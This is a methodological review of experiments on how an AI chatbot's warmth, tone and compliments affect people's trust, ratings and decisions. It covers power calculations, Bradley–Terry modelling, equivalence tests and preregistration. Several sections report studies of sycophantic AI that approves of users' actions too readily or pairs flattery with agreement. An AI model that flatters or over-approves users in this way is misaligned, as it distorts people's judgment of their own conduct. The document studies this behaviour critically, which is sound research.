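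Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten carefully chosen items are often more than enough, because the main risk is that an item produces an effect for the wrong reason. He recommends plotting the effect for each item instead of reporting only the average.

One of his examples is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the person did wrong on purpose. On average across 20 scenarios, they did, but in nearly half of the scenarios intention made little difference. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the deliberate injury to get him help rather than to punish him.

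In another study, standing in an expansive pose seemed not to affect how often people chose Black partners for a task. The averages were 23% and 22% because large effects in opposite directions canceled out. For example, participants chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one.

The disagreement is partly about the experiment's purpose. A few well-matched items can show that warmth can change people's ratings. Estimating its typical effect on ratings of a chatbot's answers takes many more items, and a mixed model can't correct for an item whose warm version contains extra advice. In either case, researchers can plot the effect for each item. The plot should also show how much spread chance alone would produce, because some items will look unusual even if the true effect is the same for all of them.

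### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the researcher shows people a warm and a neutral version side by side and wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55% for the warm one, using the usual 5% significance level. If all the choices are independent, the number needed is

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 783

Choices by the same rater aren't independent, because someone who likes warmth in one pair will probably like it in the next. If each rater makes *m* choices and the correlation between two choices by the same rater is ρ, the researcher has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

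design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 20 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the experiment needs 783 × 1.95 ≈ 1,527 comparisons, or 77 raters. Even a correlation this small means that individual raters' preferences for warmth have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 10 choices per rater, the design effect falls to 1.45, and the researcher would need fewer comparisons (1,136) but more raters (114).

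This calculation still leaves out variation among items. Detecting a 55% preference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the preference for warmth varies among items with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 items alone contribute 10/√20 ≈ 2.2 points, so no number of raters could bring the experiment to 80% power. Reaching it takes about 7,000 comparisons with 40 items and about 2,200 with 100. Each rater still needs to judge only 20 pairs if different raters get different sets.

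An interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the data, so its standard error is about twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many ratings, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about sixteen times as many. An experiment with barely enough ratings to detect an effect of tone has too few to show whether tone matters more for wrong answers than for right ones.

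### Putting warmth and error on one scale

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives every option a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores. If *P* is the probability that people choose answer A over answer B, then

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = score of A − score of B

The Bradley-Terry model describes the preference between two answers in log-odds. Chatbot Arena uses it for its rankings, and most reward models use it too. Because the effects of warmth and errors on preference are on the same scale, a researcher can ask how much warmth makes up for an error.

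Suppose a warm version beats its neutral twin 60% of the time, whether both are right or both are wrong. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A right answer beats a wrong one in the same tone 70% of the time, which gives log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Warmth therefore offsets 0.405/0.847, or about 48%, of the error. If the effects add, the four versions have these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neutral, wrong | 0 |
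| Warm, wrong | 0.405 |
| Neutral, right | 0.847 |
| Warm, right | 1.252 |

A warm wrong answer should then beat a neutral right one 39% of the time, since 0.405 − 0.847 = −0.442. Without the warmth, the wrong answer would win 30% of the time.

The exchange rate applies only to the errors in the experiment. If the error were obvious enough for right answers to win 90% of the time, the same warmth would offset only 18% of the error's effect. Even with 1,000 independent comparisons of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the 48% figure is about 31% to 65%.

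The researcher can fit all the pairs at once with a regression in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other depend on how the two differ in tone and correctness. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* uses the same form of regression for length and formatting. A tone experiment should also include a term for which answer appeared first, and let the effect of tone vary by rater and item.

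### Testing the pair that matters

The 39% prediction assumes that the effects of tone and correctness add together. The researcher can check this by showing people the warm wrong answer beside the neutral right one. With 1,000 independent comparisons of each kind of pair, a result more than about 5 percentage points from the prediction would be evidence against that assumption.

Suppose the warm wrong answer wins 50% of the time. Warmth may be worth more when an answer is wrong, an interaction between tone and correctness. The warm wrong answer should then beat the neutral wrong one about 70% of the time instead of 60%. If it still wins only 60% of those comparisons, no single set of scores fits all the choices, so the Bradley–Terry model does not hold.

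The result could also fall below 39%. Readers have only tone to choose by when two answers differ in nothing else, but if one answer says to cook chicken to 74 °C and the other says 54 °C, they may concentrate on the temperature and ignore the tone. The warm wrong answer would then win about 30% of the time, as often as a neutral wrong answer.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a related problem in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When two models were closely related, people favoured the stronger one more often than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their contests that had a winner, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. One explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details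 that differ.

The warm and neutral versions of an answer are nearly identical, and so are right and wrong answers that differ by one number. If similarity inflates both log-odds equally, the 48% exchange rate stays the same. But a right and a wrong answer in the same tone are usually more alike than a warm and a neutral one. If similarity inflated only the correctness effect, by the same factor of 1.37, the true log-odds for correctness would be 0.618 instead of 0.847. Warmth would then offset 66% of the error's effect, and the warm wrong answer would beat the neutral right one about 45% of the time.

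This is only a possibility. Arena's scores cover many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with two answers to one prompt. They found some sign of it in people's choices between summaries written by the same model, but not in one large part of that data on its own.

Analysts also have to decide how to count ties. If 36 people in 100 choose the warm version, 24 choose the neutral one and 40 see no difference, dropping the ties gives a 60% preference for warmth. Counting each tie as half a win gives 56%, which lowers the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.241. Ties are common between near-copies, making up 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when they used a statistical model that kept every tie as a separate outcome.

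### Comparing two *p*-values

Showing that warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones requires a test of the difference between the two effects. A common mistake is to draw this conclusion because the effect is significant for wrong answers but not for right ones.

In *The Decision to Verify*, warmth had a statistically significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, though the estimated effect was nearly the same when it was right. The table compares these two estimates with a pair that does appear to differ. Estimates are in log-odds, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is calculated as if the two estimates in each pair were independent, which is only approximately true.

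| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 0.66 (0.35) | 0.72 (0.33) | −0.06 (0.48) |
| More visits to other AI sources | 0.53 (0.23) | −0.16 (0.17) | 0.69 (0.29) |

In both rows, one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't, but the two effects differ by more than twice the standard error only in the second row. That difference suggests that the association depends on whether the chatbot was right, but it doesn't establish a cause, because people chose for themselves whether to consult other AI sources. A warmth × correctness term in the model of all 1,194 answers would test the difference for warmth directly.

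An interaction can also depend on the scale. In the earlier example, warmth raises acceptance of right answers from 80% to 88% and of wrong answers from 40% to 52%. The effect is larger for wrong answers in percentage points (12 compared with 8) but larger for right answers in log-odds (0.61 compared with 0.49). Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who picks the scale after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. Percentage points suit the question of how many more people will be misled, while discrimination, which hardly changes here, suits the question of whether people got worse at spotting errors.

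### When a null result means no effect

Checking whether a whole confidence interval lies within a tolerable range, as with the certainty ratings, is a form of equivalence test. Researchers can use the same test to distinguish a negligible effect of tone from an experiment too small to detect a meaningful one. They set the limits of the range (the equivalence margin) at the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and use the 90% confidence interval for a test at the 5% level.

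With a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction, three experiments might come out as follows:

| Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Too small to matter |
| 1 | 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Real, but too small to matter |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the first is evidence that tone makes little difference. An experiment needs about 857 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that a true 50–50 preference lies between 45% and 55%, slightly more than it needs to detect a 55% preference.

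In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues reported that neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed whether people rejected the flood budget. But the study could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry a developer. About 70 people with each assistant had approved the budget at first, so the difference in rejection rates between any two assistants has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

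### Trust measured afterward

Warmth may change people's decisions by increasing their trust. A mediation analysis estimates this indirect effect by multiplying the effect of warmth on trust by the association between trust and acceptance among people who saw the same tone. If warmth raises trust by 0.5 points, and each extra point of trust goes with 8 percentage points more acceptance, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points.

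Random assignment supports the first estimate but not the second, because trust was not randomly assigned. Trusting people may differ in other ways that make them accept answers. If people answer the trust questions after making the decision, the decision may even affect their trust ratings, since someone who has just followed an assistant's advice has a reason to call it trustworthy.

Yazan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't establish trust as the mechanism because they measured it after the budget decision. They also found no indirect effect of warmth through trust. People who considered the assistant more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotionally secure relying on it lost less. Warmth had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

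*The Decision to Verify* has a subtler version of the problem. It treated trust in chatbots as a stable trait and adjusted for it, but measured it after people had used the warm or neutral chatbot. If the warm chatbot raised trust, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect of warmth, as adjusting for length can.

Asking about trust before the decision ensures that trust is measured first, but it doesn't remove other differences between participants, and the question may make them more cautious. A stronger design varies trust separately from warmth, for instance by telling a random half of participants about the assistant's good record on earlier questions. That would show whether greater trust increases acceptance, although warmth could still affect acceptance in some other way.

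### What to preregister

A preregistration is a dated, public plan that researchers file before collecting data. It matters in tone experiments because researchers can choose among so many reasonable outcomes, scales, tie rules and exclusions that one choice may well give a significant result by chance. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Sticks and Stones* that claims about language model behavior often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition, with no hypotheses set in advance and no control for item difficulty. Experiments with human raters can have the same faults.

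The plan should include:

- the main outcome, the comparison that tests the hypothesis and the scale, such as "the percentage of wrong answers accepted, warm minus neutral";
- the full text of every version, and the rules for excluding items and raters;
- the numbers of raters and items, the assumptions behind them and the point at which data collection will stop;
- the model, its coding and its random effects, with the order in which to drop terms if the software can't fit it;
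- the treatment of ties, and whether the main analysis adjusts for length;
- the equivalence margin and the reason for choosing it.

Running the whole analysis on made-up data first is a good way to find gaps in the plan. Researchers can still explore the real data afterward, for example to find the kinds of question where warmth has the most effect, as long as they label those results as exploratory.

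Writing the plan after seeing the data gives much less protection. Bakshi and colleagues finalized the code for one of their tests before running it, but they had already analyzed the votes it would use, so they described the test as retrospective. New data would make the test stronger. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them. For a tone experiment, that means writing new questions and answers, because reusing the original ones would repeat any flaw in their wording.

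## What tone has been found to change

People usually notice when an answer has a warmer tone. They sometimes also find it more competent or trustworthy, but these effects are smaller and depend on the comparison and on the answer's stance. There is less evidence that tone changes what people believe or decide.

### Warmth, competence and trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, measured how a chatbot's warmth and competence affect people's opinion of it. In one part of the study, 58 people from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers told Gemini to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and one of the same three levels of competence, which made nine combinations. Each person had two exchanges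 with each combination and then rated it from 1 to 7.

The table shows how many points each instruction added to the ratings, compared with the minimal level:

| Rating | Medium warmth | Maximal warmth | Medium competence | Maximal competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.75 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| Competence | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Trust | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.56 | 3.02 |

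Warmth raised the competence ratings by about 0.4 points, and competence raised the warmth ratings by about a point. Both could be halo effects, but Gemini wrote new answers in every chat, so the content varied along with the tone. A chatbot told to be cold may leave out advice, and one told to be incompetent may give unhelpful answers that seem unkind. Each person also rated all nine combinations for warmth, so the purpose of the study was probably easy to guess.

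Trust rose by 0.54 points between minimal and medium warmth, but only by another 0.06 between medium and maximal. People rated the maximal version more than a point warmer than the medium one, so they had noticed the difference. Perceived competence and usefulness didn't rise any further. If ordinary chatbots are closer to the medium version than to the minimal one, making them warmer may increase trust very little. The calculated margin of error on the 0.06 is about 0.3 points, which is probably too small because the analysis assumes that warmth affects everyone's trust equally.

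Another 57 people chatted with versions of Gemini that showed different amounts of affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view). The highest level of affective empathy raised warmth ratings by 1.31 points but had no detectable effect on trust, competence or usefulness. The highest level of cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.50 points, competence by 0.80 and usefulness by 0.87.

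Sympathetic phrases are closer to affective empathy, so this is some evidence that they make a chatbot seem kinder without making it seem more reliable. The instruction to show cognitive empathy probably changed the content as well, since it raised ratings of how well the chatbot understood people by only 0.31 points, much less than it raised ratings of competence. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot that tries to take the user's perspective gives more relevant answers.

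### Advice in the voice of a close friend

The best evidence on whether tone changes people's judgment comes from a larger experiment with prewritten answers. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* on sycophantic AI, which approves of users' actions too readily. In this one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict, and the researchers also varied the answer's style.

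The study used four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the person asking in all four, but GPT-4o had not. In one, an expectant parent had told relatives about a six-week pregnancy at the home of a brother whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. In another, a mother quarreled with her sister for asking a 16-year-old to cook dinner. In the third, a girl told her mother that her aunt had really raised her. In the fourth, a wealthy relative upset a teenager's mother by giving the teenager a Cartier ring for Christmas.

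Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o's original answers as the approving ones and had GPT-4o write disapproving answers based on human commenters' arguments. GPT-4o then rewrote all the answers in the casual, intimate voice of a close friend without changing the content. This produced 16 texts, and each participant read one. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated their own conduct and the AI.

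The preprint's regression gives the effects below. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The last column is the sum of the effect of style in disapproving answers and the interaction between style and stance.

| Outcome | Approval instead of disapproval, plain style | Friendly style, disapproving answer | Friendly style, approving answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
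| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.23 | −0.34 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.16 | −0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.41 | −0.22 |

Approval moved people's judgment of their own conduct by about 2 points. The friendly style moved it by about 0.1 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 0.3), averaged over approving and disapproving answers. Any effect of style in these conflicts is therefore probably no more than a sixth as large as the effect of approval. The friendly style also had no detectable effect on willingness to repair the relationship or on the rated quality of the answer.

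People's messages to the other person also reflected the stance they had read. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who got disapproving responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approving ones.

The approving and disapproving answers differed in their reasons as well as their stance, so the 2-point effect includes the effect of those reasons. There was no neutral stance for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took answers meant to be neutral as approval.

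The friendly rewrites also changed some of the content. In the pregnancy example, "You are in the wrong" became "I do think you were in the wrong this time around." The friendly version left out a suggestion that this kind of insensitivity was why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family, and added that the user probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. Among the approving answers, "You're not in the wrong" became "you're definitely not in the wrong."

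All of these changes favor the user, so we would expect them to make people feel more in the right. Even with these changes, style had little effect. They could have hidden an effect of tone only if a friendly voice by itself made people more critical of their own conduct, which seems unlikely.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an AI's style is unlikely to protect people from sycophancy. Their results support this for the change they tested, since answers that approved of the user were about as influential in a machine-like style as in a friendly one. But they tested only four conflicts, and the friendly style combined warmth with informality, emojis and claims of friendship.

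In another experiment, the same researchers told 801 people that a plain answer came from either a human or an AI. The "human" label raised moral trust by 1.09 points and the rated quality of the answer by 0.64 points, but it had no detectable effect on whether people thought they themselves were in the right. This suggests that people can trust an answer more without being more influenced by it, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that they will follow the advice.

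The 1999 medical experiment on 40 seconds of compassion also found that impressions can change without affecting choices. The longer video made the doctor seem much more compassionate, but it didn't affect which treatment the women chose. Kühne and colleagues' video experiment can't test this because its viewers had no treatment decision to make.

### Praise that looks like persuasion

In disapproving answers, the friendly style raised moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty, integrity and goodwill, by 0.41 points. In approving answers, it lowered moral trust by an estimated 0.22 points, though that decline could be due to chance. People may welcome a friendly tone when an AI disapproves but become suspicious when it is both friendly and flattering.

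The two versions of the paper give different figures for this interaction. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report −0.63 for moral trust (95% confidence interval −1.16 to −0.10) and −0.57 for the likelihood of using the AI again (−1.14 to 0.00). In *Science*, they report −0.57 (−1.14 to 0.00) for moral trust and no significant effect of style on any other outcome. The discrepancy is probably a copying error.

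The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The preprint's interval for moral trust implies a *p*-value of about .02. Correcting for the six outcomes with the method the researchers name would raise it to about .12, but the *Science* article reports a corrected value below .05. The researchers may have grouped the tests differently.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern in a live chat. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either presented both sides throughout or adopted the user's opinion and argued for it. It was also either complimentary or neutral in manner. Afterward, people rated how artificial, insincere and eager to please the chatbot seemed, and the researchers reversed these ratings to get a score for authenticity from 1 to 7:

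| | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Compliments raised perceived authenticity by 0.32 points when the chatbot stayed balanced and lowered it by 0.54 points when the chatbot agreed with the user. Each estimate has a margin of error of just over 0.5 points, but the difference between them was statistically significant (*p* = .033).

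This explanation is plausible because someone who compliments you while disagreeing seems to have less reason to flatter you, whereas praise combined with agreement can look like a tactic. One participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people don't take seriously, but another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed with everything, thought it agreed because they had made good points.

Sun and Wang's experiment still can't isolate tone. The complimentary chatbot's instructions gave "You're absolutely right!" as an example of praise even when the chatbot was supposed to stay balanced, and that phrase expresses a stance. The researchers also acknowledge that the neutral chatbot was more formal.

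People may not have noticed much difference between the two manners. On a scale combining warmth, friendliness, politeness and similar qualities, they gave the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.81. The paper reports this gap as significant (*p* = .012), but its standard errors suggest that a gap this small could easily be due to chance, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. In a pilot with 98 people, the gap was 0.70.

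Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social being, by 0.54 points. Sun and Wang link this perception to greater trust through a mediation analysis, which can't establish that one caused the other. People's attitudes toward self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Between 57% and 73% of people in each group kept or strengthened their original opinion. The complimentary and neutral groups differed by 3 to 5 percentage points, which is well within chance for groups of about 56 people.

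Yazan and colleagues also suggested that suspicion of praise could explain the results of their flood-budget experiment. But their warm assistant praised people while disagreeing with most of them, whereas in Sun and Wang's experiment, praise backfired only when the chatbot agreed with the user.

### Humor, formality and decisions

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) tested whether the tone of an AI's explanation changes decisions. In three online experiments, 292 people rated how much they wanted to see fictional films, 338 gave opinions on controversies such as school uniforms, and 215 predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

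Participants made each judgment three times, first with no explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in a randomly assigned tone. The tones were neutral, formal, authoritative, humorous and casual, with romantic replacing casual for films. None was specifically warm, though the researchers defined the casual tone as friendly and conversational. The group that saw a neutral explanation twice was a control for changes caused simply by answering again.

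Tone had no detectable overall effect on people's interest in the films (*p* = .18) or on their predictions about defendants (*p* = .95). It did affect opinions (*p* = .002), accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people changed their answers. Only humor stood out, with people who saw a humorous argument becoming less favorable to the position it supported, compared with those who saw a neutral, formal or authoritative one. The casual tone did not differ detectably from the neutral one.

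Okoso and colleagues suggest that humor made the arguments seem less credible, but the rewriting may also have weakened the arguments themselves. The neutral argument for canceling student debt was that graduates could contribute more effectively to the economy. The humorous version had a joke about a "financial spa day" and the vaguer, less certain claim that the economy "might actually start to look like it's had its morning coffee."

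The order of the explanations may have hidden other effects. By the time people read the explanation in their assigned tone, they had already given two answers and read a neutral explanation with the same content. Many probably repeated their previous answer. A new group that read only the explanation in the assigned tone might have responded more strongly.

People also reacted to the same tone in opposite ways. One participant found the casual explanations of reoffending risk more human and trustworthy, while another thought them inappropriate for such a serious topic. When the researchers asked whether the change in expression had affected their opinions, 74 people said yes and 88 said no, not counting those who missed the change or gave irrelevant answers. These self-reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that tone can affect readers differently even when its average effect is near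 zero.

Some of those differences may depend on age. In the film experiment, older participants responded better than younger ones to formal advertisements and worse to romantic ones, with correlations of 0.31 and −0.31. But Okoso and colleagues tested many combinations of tones and personal traits, so this needs to be confirmed with new data.

### Why the results differ

In many experiments, including Sun and Wang's and Yazan and colleagues', the neutral chatbot already seems fairly warm, so a warm version has little room to stand out. Kadambi and colleagues also tested a minimally warm chatbot, and found their effect on trust with that one. Their results may therefore agree with the others better than they first appear to, because coldness can lower trust even if extra warmth does little to raise it.

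The type of question may also matter. Someone who asks for a fact often has no opinion of their own, so their impression of the source may decide whether they accept the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm chatbot seemed to make people more willing to accept its answers to factual questions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people were judging their own conduct and had a clear verdict to accept or resist, so tone may have had less effect.

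This explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm by comparing separate studies, because the studies also differed in their chatbots, tones and measures. Okoso and colleagues' results don't fit a simple division between factual and personal questions, since tone affected opinions on public controversies but not personal taste in films.

Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned the topic of conversation, which makes the comparison fairer. People who discussed relationships or healthy living felt closer to the chatbot and rated its warmth higher than those who discussed biology or history (4.37 compared with 3.80). Ratings of trust, competence and usefulness didn't detectably differ.

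These comparisons show only that some ratings were higher for personal topics. The researchers describe personal topics as amplifying the effects of warmth and competence, but that would mean the same increase in warmth had a larger effect when people discussed their own lives. With 28 people discussing personal topics and 30 discussing academic ones, the study was probably too small to detect such a difference unless it was large.

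### A popular financial adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that people prefer a friendly financial adviser even when its guidance is worse. Participants played investors with set preferences, such as steady dividends. Each discussed four stocks with an extroverted AI adviser and four with a conscientious one, in random order. After each set, they ranked the stocks and rated the adviser. The researchers had valid data from 31 people, although the average ratings are consistent with only 26 questionnaires.

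People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7) than the conscientious one (4.89; *p* = .005). But after talking to the extroverted adviser, their rankings matched a financial expert's less closely. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one.

The experiment can't show that the friendly tone made people overlook bad advice, because the advisers wrote their own replies. The researchers also defined the extroverted adviser as low in conscientiousness, and that instruction may have made its explanations less careful. People could have liked its manner, its simpler explanations or something else about its replies.

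The difference in guidance is also uncertain. A person who ranks only four stocks at random will often get a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. With about 30 people per adviser, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.3, about twice the observed gap of 0.14.

The study has better evidence that people struggle to judge the quality of advice. In a comparison with 29 other participants, one adviser knew the client's preferences and the other did not. When the informed adviser had learned those preferences correctly, people's rankings had an average correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, compared with 0.11 for the uninformed adviser. Yet they rated the two advisers' competence almost identically, at 5.86 and 5.81. People who can't see a difference in quality may well choose by tone, but Takayanagi and colleagues did not test this. They could have tested it by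 rewriting the conscientious adviser's replies in an extroverted voice, checking that the advice was unchanged, and comparing people's rankings.

### From single answers to long conversations

Most of these findings come from one answer or a few minutes of chat. Cheng and colleagues' style experiment used a single message, and the chats in Sun and Wang's study lasted 5.8 minutes on average. Kadambi and colleagues' participants had 18 exchanges, but the chatbot's character changed after every two. None of the participants in these three studies had time to get used to one assistant.

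The effect of stance was smaller but still clear in Cheng and colleagues' longer chats about real conflicts. We can't tell from this whether an effect of tone would last, because the researchers told both the approving and the disapproving chatbot to be polite, respectful and empathic.

First impressions of warmth probably carry over to the start of a real conversation, since that is roughly what the short experiments measured. After that, the effect could grow or fade. A comfortable user may reveal more and so get better advice, or may stop checking the answers. Compliments may also please users less after many replies, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that they could even arouse suspicion if the assistant always agrees.

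The finding that tone has no detectable effect on beliefs may not apply to long use. A tone effect of 0.1 points on one judgment would hardly matter, but nobody knows whether such effects accumulate over months of daily conversation. Kadambi and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which people who saw a chatbot as more human also reported greater changes in how they related to other people. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot's manner caused the changes.

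A longer experiment could separate tone from content with two models. One would write each reply in a neutral tone, and the other would rewrite it in the tone assigned to that user. When users asked the same opening question, the researcher could compare replies with matching content in different tones. Later replies would also differ in content because people would ask different things, partly in response to the tone. The researcher could still measure the overall effect of having a warm assistant for several weeks if the analysis included everyone assigned to each tone, even those who stopped using the assistant.
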